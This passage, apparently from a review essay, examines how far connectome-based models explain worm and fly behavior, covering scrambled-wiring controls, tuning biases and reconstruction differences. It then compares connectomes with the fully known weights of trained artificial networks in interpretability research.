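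Now suppose an experimenter records B and finds that its activity is 0.8. The student's gain for B must then be 0.8, and the only gain for C that still gives D the right activity is 0.2, so one recording corrects both neurons. Recording A would not have helped, because A's activity was the same in both networks. The theory can rank neurons by how much recording each would reveal about the rest, according to the summary of Beiran's talk on World Wide, a neuroscience seminar site.

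The connectome matters in this example because, if the connection strengths were unknown too, recording B would not be enough to determine C's activity. For instance, C's activity could be 0.4 and its connection to D could have a strength of 0.5, and D would still receive 0.2. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that models with and without a known connectome have qualitatively different sets of solutions. Creamer and colleagues had similarly combined the worm's connectome with recordings, by fitting the strengths of real connections to the recorded activity.

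The degeneracy is the same problem that Prinz and colleagues found in the crab's stomach circuit, where many combinations of settings produced a normal rhythm. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar add a way to reduce it, but their student networks have two advantages that a model of a real fly lacks. The student's connections are exactly the teacher's, whereas a fly map is missing more than half of the synapses and all of the gap junctions. The student's neurons also follow the same equations as the teacher's, so the right solution always exists. A fly model may match every recorded neuron and still be wrong about the others because its equations are wrong, and the modeler would discover this only by recording some of those other neurons.

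## Tests with scrambled and borrowed wiring

A model can behave realistically even if its wiring is wrong, just as it can with the wrong equations. To test whether the real wiring is responsible for a result, researchers replace it with scrambled wiring, called a null, or with wiring borrowed from another animal, and see what changes. The need for such tests became a public issue in March 2026, when a company released a video of a simulated fly.

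### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems is a neurotechnology company in San Francisco. In its video, a virtual fly follows a taste toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The foundation works on methods for testing brain emulations, which are computer copies meant to reproduce a brain's internal activity as well as its behavior.

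Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system worked. The company joined three published models: Shiu's simulation of the whole brain, Lappalainen's model of the visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Philip Shiu himself is Eon's head of engineering. The combined system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

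1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons, including DNa01 and DNa02 for steering, oDN1 for forward speed and MN9 for feeding.
4. Controllers in the body model turn these signals into joint movements, which change what the fly senses.

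Apart from the visual model, only the second step uses the connectome. Eon's developers chose by hand how strongly each event activates the sensory neurons and how much each output neuron affects movement. The walking controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate real flies, could already coordinate six legs. In a living fly, the nerve cord handles much of this coordination, but the simulation has no nerve cord. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The visual model currently influences the simulated fly's behavior so little that Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative".

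Eon also acknowledged that its brain model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that the system reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that descend from the brain to the nerve cord. The company wrote that its results did not prove that structure alone could produce everything a fly does, which is a much weaker claim than having uploaded a fly.

The Carboncopies Foundation objected that a body with ready-made movements can hide errors in the brain model. If the walking controller turns any forward command into smooth steps, even a random signal may look like fly behavior. The virtual world may also have left the simulated fly only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so a short script could have produced much the same video. The foundation wants developers to compare a model's internal activity with that of real flies, for example by checking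 whether the model has a working compass.

Srinivas Turaga similarly said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed. He said it was fair to describe this as "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Tests in living flies had supported the brain model's earlier predictions about feeding and grooming, but the video did not test them further.

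### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted a preprint, *The digital sphinx* (2026). They used an artificial neural network to connect a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They kept the worm simulation fixed and trained the artificial network with deep reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. After training, the worm simulation could make the fly body reproduce the leg movements of a walking fly, although worms have no legs.

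The sphinx shows that a brain model doesn't necessarily work like a fly's just because the body moves like a fly. The same point applies to work other than Eon's. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also used reinforcement learning, to train a network with the structure of the fly's connectome to move a simulated body. The body walked stably, but that does not by itself show that the fly's wiring was needed.

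The sphinx has a trained network between the brain and the body, whereas in Eon's system, according to Eon, the links between the brain and body models were set by hand and the training went into the walking controllers. The sphinx does not show that wiring is irrelevant. Brunton and her colleagues argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning took place in the artificial network, but they did not test this. In public reviews for the journal *eLife*, one reviewer asked them to run this control and another with a shuffled worm connectome. A second reviewer noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. A third suspected that the method would be harder to apply to behaviors such as visual navigation.

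The third reviewer also asked how the researchers could have told that the model was meaningless if they had put a fly's brain in it without knowing from the start that it was wrong.

### A connectome without training

Training can make up for bad wiring, so one approach is to leave the network untrained. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues built a network of 172,433 spiking neurons from Bates's map and kept Shiu's equations and settings unchanged. They placed it in the NeuroMechFly body with two fixed rules, one to turn odors and looming objects into sensory activity and one to turn the network's output into movement.

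The virtual flies had to find 32 odor sources behind walls in nine arenas. With the real wiring, they reached 95% of them. When the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners, keeping the number and signs of its connections, the flies reached 18%. The researchers also replayed the leg commands from each successful run with the senses off and the starting direction turned by 30 degrees. The flies then reached only 2% of the sources, so finding an odor depended on responding to the surroundings.

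The wiring contributed less to this success than the percentages suggest. The hand-written movement rule works out which side the odor is on, then multiplies the turn by the network's balance between mushroom-body output neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. This balance was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring. When the researchers fixed it at 1.44 by hand in a test with three odor sources, flies with shuffled wiring reached an average of 2.55 sources, and flies with no mushroom body reached all three.

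The tests that Minnick and colleagues ran without a body are better evidence that the wiring matters. They stimulated 15 pathways with known roles and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven pathways met that standard with the mapped wiring and failed when the researchers shuffled it. For example, neurons that detect looming objects activated the giant fiber, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump. The giant fiber did not activate the motor neuron for the jump, because in living flies that link relies partly on gap junctions, which the map lacks. It did so once the researchers added a connection by hand. In general, a pathway could activate its target if it supplied at least about 2% of the target's synapses.

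### What a scrambled connectome changes

Comparing real wiring with scrambled wiring can test only the features that the scrambling changed. A common method replaces two connections, from neuron A to B and from C to D, with connections from A to D and from C to B. Every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections. But if A detects a smell and D carries commands toward the legs, the swap connects them directly, while in the real brain several neurons may lie between them.

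In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) found that such shortcuts could decide the outcome. Simulated animals with simplified fly brains evolved for 600 generations in a world where they had to find food. Scrambling raised the share of smell output that went straight to descending neurons from 0.012% to more than 10%. By the end, animals that started with scrambled wiring did better than those that started with the fly's. When Park scrambled everything except the connections from sensory neurons and those onto descending neurons, the two groups did about equally well.

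Park then added shortcuts to the fly's own wiring, and the animals evolved higher fitness in all ten repetitions. Adding more shortcuts helped more, but a similar number of swaps elsewhere did not. The scrambled brains' advantage appeared late, and Park detected no difference in fitness averaged over the whole run. The task also favored a quick reaction to smells. Even so, the problem extends beyond this simplified brain. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, made 20 scrambled versions of a whole-fly connectome and found that these also had shorter paths from sensory neurons to outputs.

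Scrambling can also lengthen the wiring. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, connected the fly's wiring to a model of its eye and trained the connection strengths on simple visual tasks. The network could tell circles from stars 64% of the time. Networks rewired without regard to distance reached 70%, partly because their long connections spread the signal through most of the brain within the three steps the model allowed. The real wiring did better only when the scrambled networks had connections of the same lengths as the fly's. Networks with the same total length but fewer, longer connections still did better than the real wiring. These results suggest that the fly's wiring is efficient for its length, but not that it is the best wiring for seeing shapes.

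*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in an untrained model of the larva's brain, the exact wiring governed how inputs traveled, but the overall response depended instead on the number and strength of each neuron's connections.

### Tuning each wiring fairly

Modelers often adjust the properties that a map leaves out until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the scrambled wiring. Suppose each wiring works under half of all possible settings, independently of the other. If a modeler keeps only the settings that suit the real wiring, the real wiring will succeed every time and the scrambled wiring half the time, although neither is better.

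In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu measured how much this matters by comparing real and scrambled wiring in three ways:

- **Shared settings:** choose settings under which the real wiring works, then use them for both.
- **Separate tuning:** find the best settings for each wiring.
- **Separate tuning within measured limits:** do the same, but allow only settings that agree with independent measurements from flies.

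One test used a model of the mushroom body, whose main neurons, the Kenyon cells, connect to output neurons. An odor activates some of the Kenyon cells. When dopamine signals a reward or punishment, the synapses from those active cells weaken, which changes the model's response to the odor. The model learned 60 odors in sequence, and Liu scored how accurately it remembered whether each was good or bad. The scrambled version swapped the Kenyon cells' output connections across their three main subtypes.

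The real wiring scored 0.09 higher with shared settings, and separate tuning gave the same result. But when Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower.

The reversal came from the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype, which has not been measured. The higher this share was, the worse the real wiring did, whereas the scrambled wiring was unaffected because it had mixed the subtypes' outputs. The subtype makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells and is the most easily excited, so it should make up more than 17.7% of the active ones. Yet most settings under which the real model learned well had a lower share. A modeler who looked for settings that worked would therefore have selected ones that the fly probably does not use.

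More recent calcium imaging allows an estimate of the share. An odor activates about 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10% of the 1,771 αβ cells and 7% of the 2,489 γ cells, so the share is

(0.30 × 917) / (0.30 × 917 + 0.10 × 1,771 + 0.07 × 2,489) ≈ 0.44

When Liu tested shares around this value, the model learned under only one of 120 settings with the real wiring, but under about 30% of them with scrambled wiring. Flies do learn odors with their real wiring, so the model probably lacks something important, and the result is not evidence that the fly's wiring is bad.

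### Two claims that held up

Two of the advantages Liu tested remained in every available comparison. The scores below measure different things, so they can't be compared across rows.

| Feature of the real wiring | Shared settings | Separate tuning | Within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells' outputs, arranged by subtype | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
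| Compass wiring, for remembering a heading | +0.72 | About +0.6 | No suitable measurements |

In the fly, dopamine neurons that signal reward and those that signal punishment mostly reach different output neurons. Mixing these pathways made learning worse in 88% of the settings in which the model with the real wiring learned well, and improved it in none. But this result comes from the same flawed mushroom-body model, so it needs rechecking in one that learns with a realistic share of active cells.

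The compass result is clearer. The real wiring kept a stable bump of activity under 42% of 400 settings, while fully rewired versions did so under none of them. Limiting swaps to neighboring neurons, which preserved some of the circuit's spatial layout, did not change the conclusion.

However, Liu adjusted only six general properties of the compass, and a model with more freedom can compensate for bad wiring. In an earlier study, Yad trained a separate setting for every neuron. The network with the real wiring held a heading better than 24 of 30 scrambled versions that kept each neuron's number of connections, which was not enough to rule out chance. So the real wiring may be necessary for a compass with few adjustable properties but not for one in which every neuron can be tuned. Some of Yad's scrambled networks also stored the heading on a distorted loop instead of a round ring.

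As a control, Liu also reversed the direction of every connection in the visual model flyvis, which is equivalent to rotating the whole circuit by 180 degrees. The rotated wiring can do the task almost as well as the original if its other settings are rotated too, with an error of 5.36 compared with 5.25. With the original settings, its error was 7.01, worse than scrambled wiring (5.74) and a network that always reports no motion (5.77). After 20,000 rounds of retraining, it still ranked below the scrambled wiring. Starting from settings trained for the real wiring can therefore make an almost equally good circuit appear worse than a scrambled one.

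Starting values also matter over short training runs. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that flyvis's early advantage over a random network disappeared when both started from the same random values and the random network kept each neuron's number of connections. That comparison covered only the first ten steps of training.

### Same wiring, different mechanisms

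The trained versions of flyvis all have the same wiring, but Lappalainen and colleagues found that they can detect motion in different ways. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) used all 50 trained versions to test how much such differences affect conclusions about mechanisms.

Dhawan silenced the motion detectors T4 and T5 and checked whether the models still reported the motion in eight short clips as they had before. Forty models did so for at most two clips, eight for three or four, and two for six. An experimenter with only one model could have concluded either that these cells were essential or that the model could largely do without them. The test is also imperfect because the part of the model that reports motion takes input directly from T4 and T5, so silencing them removes some of that part's input as well as changing the circuit.

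Dhawan then looked for small sets of cell types that could preserve the tuning of T4 and T5. The search started from a core of 21 types and could add as many as 15 more, but it succeeded in only 25 of the 50 models. The cell type Mi1 was in all 25 successful sets, but Mi4, which is central to the published explanation of T4, was in only 17. The search's success had no detectable relation to how well a model did its task. Across all the models, the preferred directions of the T4 and T5 subtypes came within 45 degrees of the real fly's in 190 of 400 cases, compared with about 100 expected from random directions.

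For comparison, Dhawan trained ordinary image-processing networks, with no fly wiring, on the same task. Both kinds of network reversed the direction of motion in an illusion that also affects flies. Neither reproduced another illusion, in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of gradually changing brightness. So when a model with fly wiring reproduces one of the fly's illusions, the wiring is not necessarily the cause.

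The definition of success also affects which neurons seem important. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) searched a connectome-based walking simulation for the smallest set of neurons that could do each of two tasks. Apart from the required input and output neurons, the two best sets used 11 neurons between them, only three of which were in both.

### When the map itself changes

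All these comparisons assume that the reconstructed wiring is correct, but reconstructions differ. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila compared nine versions of the compass circuit. Four came from different flies, and each of the other five came from one of those flies with one reconstruction step changed. Using a different synapse-detection program changed one fly's reconstructed circuit by about 80% of the smallest difference between two flies.

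Yad and Nabila then trained networks with each of the four flies' wiring to remember a heading. The networks were off by at most 1.6 degrees on their own wiring. When transferred to another fly's wiring without retraining, they were typically off by 82 to 92 degrees, while guessing would be off by 90. They also failed on other versions of the same fly's wiring. For example, networks trained on the male's wiring were off by 13 to 74 degrees on a version that differed only in keeping more weak connections.

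The networks failed because of how they had learned to store a heading. To hold a heading without new input, their activity must neither grow nor shrink from one step to the next. A 1% loss at each step leaves about 67% of the activity after 40 steps (0.99⁴⁰), and a 1% gain raises it to about 149%. Changing every connection strength in the trained networks by 1% raised their errors to between 10 and 28 degrees, so almost any change of map would make them fail. These failures don't show that one fly's compass could not work with another's wiring. In recordings from living flies, the compass drifted gradually in the dark.

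Training with random disturbances made the networks sturdier but less precise. Yad and Nabila also tried readjusting about 30 settings, one for each cell type, after a transfer. This cut the typical error from 45 to 8 degrees between maps of the same fly that differed only in which connections were filtered out. With a different synapse detector the error fell only to 61 degrees, and with a different fly only to 57. A modeler therefore cannot assume that a result from one map will hold for another map of the same animal.

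### Requirements for a fair test

A fair test starts with a more specific claim than "the wiring matters," because scrambling a whole brain changes many things at once. Liu scrambled only the dopamine pathways, which tested one feature and left the rest intact. Researchers also need to measure what else the scrambling changed, including connection lengths and the number of steps from the senses to the muscles.

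Each wiring should then receive the same amount of tuning, from starting values that do not favor either. Liu also recommends a placebo comparison between two scrambled networks, one of which the modeler treats as real. Any consistent advantage for that network must come from the method. In the compass model, this false advantage was as large as 0.18 with shared settings.

The model's settings should agree with measurements from the animal, and the model with the real wiring still has to work with those settings. If it doesn't, as in the mushroom body, the researchers need a better model before they can compare wirings. They should also repeat the test with several trained versions of the model and at least two reconstructions. They should then check the proposed mechanism against recordings or by silencing the same cells in living animals.

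The experiment by Minnick and colleagues meets some of these requirements. They trained nothing and set standards for the pathway tests in advance. But they gave the shuffled brain a synaptic strength that Shiu's team had chosen for the real one. In a recorded run, only 2% of the neurons in the shuffled mushroom body were active, compared with 77% in the real one. Stronger synapses might have made the shuffled brain active enough to approach the odors too, so the gap between 95% and 18% may partly reflect a synaptic strength that suited only the real brain.

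## What artificial weights specify that a connectome leaves out

A modeler who compares real wiring with scrambled wiring has to choose the properties that the connectome leaves out. A trained artificial network requires no such choices, because its weights and the code that uses them specify the whole calculation.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, studies what happens inside artificial networks. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he wrote that his job was easier than a neuroscientist's partly because he had the weights as well as the connections. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), which Olah co-wrote, states that a connectome shows neuroscientists only which weights are not zero.

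Newer connectomes allow rough estimates of connection strength and sign. But they can be incomplete, so a connection missing from a fly map may still exist in the fly.

### Item by item

| | Trained artificial network | Connectome of a worm or fly |
|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | Complete and exact | Most strong connections, fewer of the weak ones; no gap junctions in the fly maps |
| Sign | Exact | A guess from transmitters and sometimes receptors |
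| Strength | Exact | Synapse count, a rough guide |
| How each unit responds to its input | Exact | Missing |
| Timing | Set by the order of the calculation | Missing |
| Signals outside the connections | None | Missing, though peptides and other modulators carry many |
| Change during use | Weights normally stay the same | Synapses change, but the map covers one moment |
| Repeating an experiment | On the same network, as often as necessary | On another animal, with somewhat different wiring |

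Some of what the middle column lists is in the code rather than the file of weights, including the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output and the order in which the layers run. The rule is usually simple and often the same for every unit in a layer. Animals' neurons are much less uniform, and differences in their membrane currents can determine whether a circuit works, as in the simulations of the crab's stomach. The nearest equivalent to these currents in an artificial unit is its bias, which is in the file.

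Timing is also simpler in artificial networks. A computer normally finishes one layer before it starts the next, so a slower machine produces the same output. But in the fly's T4 motion-detecting cells, a delay in one input helps determine which direction of motion the cell prefers. Artificial units also affect each other only through the calculations in the code, whereas peptides in the worm can activate a neuron within seconds without a synapse.

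The table's entry on change during use needs a qualification, because a language model's responses change during a conversation as the earlier text becomes part of its input. This happens without lasting learning. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, wrote in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that no current AI can learn fully continuously and that its store of knowledge stays fixed after training. Most language models also use a step called attention, which recalculates for each text how much each word should draw on the others. The same weights can therefore route information differently from one sentence to the next, somewhat as modulators change which of an animal's connections are working. Researchers can record all of these temporary values in a model, but they cannot do this with an animal's modulators.

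In practice, the ability to repeat experiments may matter as much as the weights. Olah can record how every unit in a network responds to millions of images, without measurement noise, and return to the same units the next day. He can also change a single weight, which is the kind of precise control that Bargmann and Marder wanted in animals. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers can measure and replicate a model's training history.

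Several laboratories can also study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in a certain layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects cars. He contrasts this with neuroscience, where each brain has different neurons. The contrast is weaker for the worm, whose neurons biologists can identify in every individual. The advantage also applies only to copies of one trained network, because training the same design again can produce different weights and a different mechanism, as it did with the 50 versions of flyvis.

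Some artificial networks are also simpler than their size suggests. Image classifiers usually repeat each detector at every position in the picture, with the same weights each time. By Olah's count, this leaves only about 1,000 different units in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex. The columns of the fly's visual system also repeat, but the copies are only roughly alike.

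### A network with four connections

Suppose an input unit connects to two middle units, A and B, which both connect to an output unit. A bare connectome would list only these four connections.

Suppose first that every connection has a strength of 1 and that each unit adds up its inputs. If all four connections are excitatory, raising the input by 1 raises A and B by 1 each, and the output by 2. If the connections from A and B to the output are inhibitory instead, the same change lowers the output by 2. If only the connection from B to the output is inhibitory, the two effects cancel and the output stays the same. There are 16 ways to assign signs to the four connections. Four make the output rise, four make it fall and eight leave it unchanged, so the graph alone does not determine even whether the output will rise, fall or stay the same.

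Now suppose that someone supplies the full details:

A = f(input − 20)

B = f(20 − input)

output = A + B

As before, f turns negative values into zero. A has an incoming weight of 1 and a bias of −20, and B has an incoming weight of −1 and a bias of 20. Both weights onto the output are 1, and the output's bias is 0. These seven numbers and the rules for using them determine the output for every input. For an input of 23, A is 3 and B is 0, so the output is 3. For an input of 15, A is 0 and B is 5, so the output is 5. For an input of 20, A and B are both 0, so the output is 0.

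If the last line were output = 10 − A − B instead, the outputs would be 7, 5 and 10. The graph would be the same, but the network would respond most strongly to an input of 20, which drew the weakest response in the first version.

The seven numbers allow perfect prediction and a good deal of control, since anyone can calculate what changing them would do. An explanation would be a different kind of statement, such as "the output is the distance between the input and 20." To find it, a person has to notice that A is active only above 20 and B only below it. Even then, the numbers don't show what the network is for. If the input is a room's temperature in degrees Celsius, the output might measure how uncomfortable the room is, but the input could be any other quantity.

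Many other sets of weights would produce the same behavior. For instance, doubling A's incoming weight and bias and halving its weight onto the output would leave every output unchanged. Some detail in the exact values therefore makes no difference to the behavior, and explaining the network partly means finding out which detail that is. This takes a few minutes with four connections but is much harder in a large language model, which has billions of weights.

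### Making sense of more weights

Voss and colleagues compare a trained network to a compiled computer program, the form of a program that a machine runs. All the instructions are there, but a reader has to work out what each stored value stands for. The comparison may understate the difficulty, because people usually write a program in readable form before compiling it, and a trained network never had a readable form.

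The first of the three difficulties they describe is that a weight means little until researchers know what the units at both ends respond to. For image classifiers, one remedy is feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to make a chosen unit more active. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit probably detects dogs' heads, and if only an eye appears, it probably responds mainly to eyes. Researchers can then use the picture to label the unit.

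The second is that important influences often pass through several layers. Researchers can estimate an indirect influence by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the results. For the first version of the small network, this gives

(1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0

which suggests that the input has no effect on the output, although the output changes whenever the input moves toward or away from 20. The estimate fails because it ignores f, which switches A or B off. Voss and colleagues ran into the same problem in InceptionV1. Some of its units detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Units two layers earlier that respond to fine texture can excite or inhibit these boundary detectors, depending on the picture, but in the multiplied weights the two effects cancel.

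The third difficulty is the number of weights. Researchers usually examine only the largest ones, and Voss and colleagues did not know how much the many small ones contributed. Biologists are similarly unsure about the weak connections in the worm and the fly.

Even so, Olah wrote in 2021 that with enough effort people can "literally read algorithms directly off the weights". Voss and colleagues were surprised at how rarely anyone tried.

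### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

Access to every detail of a system may not help much if the methods for studying it are poor. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood. Nearly identical versions of it ran the Apple I computer and the Atari game console.

Another team had removed the chip's packaging with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, much as biologists reconstruct a connectome. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so the wiring was enough to build a simulation that could run the original games.

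Engineers also know what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. That circuit is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore compare their results with that explanation.

The researchers used *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's "behaviors." Nobody played the games, and the simulation ran only the first ten seconds of each. In the equivalent of an ablation experiment, the researchers jammed each transistor in the "on" state and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any of another 200 stopped two, and any of another 186 stopped just one. The rest made no difference. The transistors that only one game needed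 belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, so it would be wrong to call any of them *Donkey Kong* transistors.

The other methods also gave results that were partly right or easy to misread:

- An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types by their connections. It found real patterns, such as a group that stores information, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
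- Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel. A neuroscientist might have called them brightness detectors, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- Activity averaged over parts of the chip had rhythms like those in recordings from brains. They were byproducts of the calculation.
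- A statistical test of whether past activity in one part helps predict activity in another showed that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results. In one game it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that reduced all the activity to six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

None of this revealed the adder or the cycle of reading and carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods would not be enough even with unlimited data.

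Jonas and Kording acknowledged that better methods might succeed. An experimenter could make the chip repeat a single operation, so that jamming a transistor would show its part in that operation. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained an adder could look for one. New analyses could search for levels of organization or compare several chips. They blamed neuroscientists' methods rather than the neuroscientists themselves, and described their study as a check on the naive use of those methods.

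The work on the worm's touch circuit supports this objection, because it succeeded by testing a few well-chosen neurons on one simple response. Starting a video game requires at least 44% of the chip's transistors, so jamming them one by one is more like removing parts of an animal to see whether it survives. The chip study is good evidence that complete access doesn't make up for a poorly chosen experiment, but weaker evidence about what careful experimenters could do.

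The chip also had an advantage over trained networks because its designers divided it into parts with simple functions, such as adders, that an analyst can find. Engineers choose a network's layers but not what its units will detect, and the useful parts may not have such clear boundaries.

### What would count as a description

The puzzle of having all the data and no explanation predates today's language models. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that researchers know an artificial network's connections, the behavior of every unit, the rule that trained it and every example it learned from. The paper asks what it would mean to understand such a network and which few measurements might have been enough to reach that understanding. It suggests that the answers could change which experiments neuroscientists choose, though they probably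 would not explain brains directly.

Lillicrap and Kording said that a useful description would let engineers write the code for a capable network without training it. By that standard, nobody understood the image classifiers of 2019, although many people understood their training code, which can be shorter than 100 lines.

Work on artificial networks gave some evidence that a short description of them might be impossible. Researchers who tried to compress classifiers of everyday photographs could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people found the compressed networks no easier to understand. Much of the information such a network needs is also arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no one could work this out from a general rule.

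Some neuroscientists hope to summarize the brain the way physicists summarize a gas, using quantities like temperature and pressure instead of listing every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that this would work for complex tasks. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may differ from the others and carry the effects of the animal's whole life.

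Their argument is stronger for the information a network stores than for how the network works. A telephone directory also has no short summary, because the numbers are arbitrary, but it is easy to explain how to look up a name in alphabetical order. A network could likewise store millions of unrelated facts and retrieve them all in a few similar ways. Researchers have to study real networks to find out whether they work like this. As of 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* found little agreement among researchers on an overall framework for the field's results.

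Olah compared language models with brains again in a 2026 talk at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if people can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain. He is right that researchers have better access to the models, but his conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Lillicrap and Kording noted that brains might have features, such as strongly separate modules, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. A fly's feeding circuit could be easier to explain than a language model, even though biologists know far less about the circuit's connections.

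### Looking for the training code in the wiring

Lillicrap and Kording advised neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn, because the code that trains an artificial network is much easier to understand than the trained network. For connectomics, this meant paying more attention to large-scale anatomy and recurring patterns of connection, which genes probably specify, than to exactly which neuron connects to which.

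Marblestone used their argument to defend connectomes in a December 2025 interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Patel asked why even a perfect map would explain the brain, when AI researchers have every weight and still can't say why language models are intelligent. Marblestone replied that researchers do have a description of the models, because they know the architecture, learning rule, starting values, training data and loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). Patel objected that people know these things because they built the models. Nobody learned them by reading the weights, which are the part of a model that a connectome resembles.

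Marblestone answered that biologists should try to describe the brain in the same terms. He wants to know how the brain learns and what evolution has set it up to learn. He does not need to know how it represents the Golden Gate Bridge, since that is bound to be some complicated learned pattern. In AI, the training code answers the equivalent questions. Biologists have no such code, but the wiring may contain some evidence of how the brain is set up to learn.

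He accepts that the wiring would not reveal the learning method by itself, but he sees the connectome as a huge number of constraints on existing theories. If two theories of learning require different connections, a map can help rule one out. It could also settle many basic questions at once, such as how many kinds of dopamine signal there are, or whether the front of the brain connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual areas. Answering each with its own experiment would take much longer.

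In Asterisk, Marblestone notes that the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's center for learning. He takes this as a sign that brains use many specialized training signals. In its first stage of training, a language model learns mostly from one signal, the error in predicting the next word.

This is a favorable case, because other experiments had already shown that dopamine changes the synapses there. Someone with only the wiring would see about 20 groups of neurons ending in separate compartments and would have no reason to think they carry training signals. Marblestone has a stake in the question, since he runs Convergent Research, which supports connectome projects. One of them, E11 Bio, is developing maps that also show which molecules are present at each synapse. He told Patel that even these maps would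 not be equivalent to the synaptic weights.

His argument probably works better for insects than for the human cortex. Strong connections are mostly consistent from one fly to the next, which suggests that the fly's genes specify much of its wiring. A fly connectome may therefore resemble a network's architecture and starting weights more than its trained weights. In a brain that learns more, a larger share of the fine wiring may reflect the individual's experience.

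Knowing the design would still leave a lot to explain. Goodfire's *Intentional design* calls the outcome of training a mystery at all but the coarsest level, because developers cannot predict how most of their choices will affect a model. They train it, test it, adjust the setup and try again.

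## What complete access to artificial networks has explained so far

The wiring diagram of an artificial network is complete, so any failure to explain the network must have a cause other than missing data. Since about 2020, researchers have been testing how much this complete access helps them explain, first with image classifiers and then with commercial language models.

### From neurons to features

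In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined the inputs to the car detector in InceptionV1. Units that respond to windows excite it from the top of its field of view and inhibit it from the bottom. Units that respond to wheels do the reverse. The researchers could see this arrangement in the weights only after they had run the network on pictures to work out what each unit responds to. A year later, Cammarata's group wrote the weights of a small curve-detecting network by hand, modeled on the one in InceptionV1. For that small part of the network, they met Lillicrap and Kording's standard of being able to build it without training.

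Most units were harder to interpret. InceptionV1 passes the car detector's signal on to units that mainly detect dogs, and in language models a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Even an exact wiring diagram is hard to read because most neurons have no single meaning.

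Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that each correspond to one recognizable concept. The best-documented attempt to trace how features interact in a commercial model came from Anthropic in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model.

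### Building an attribution graph

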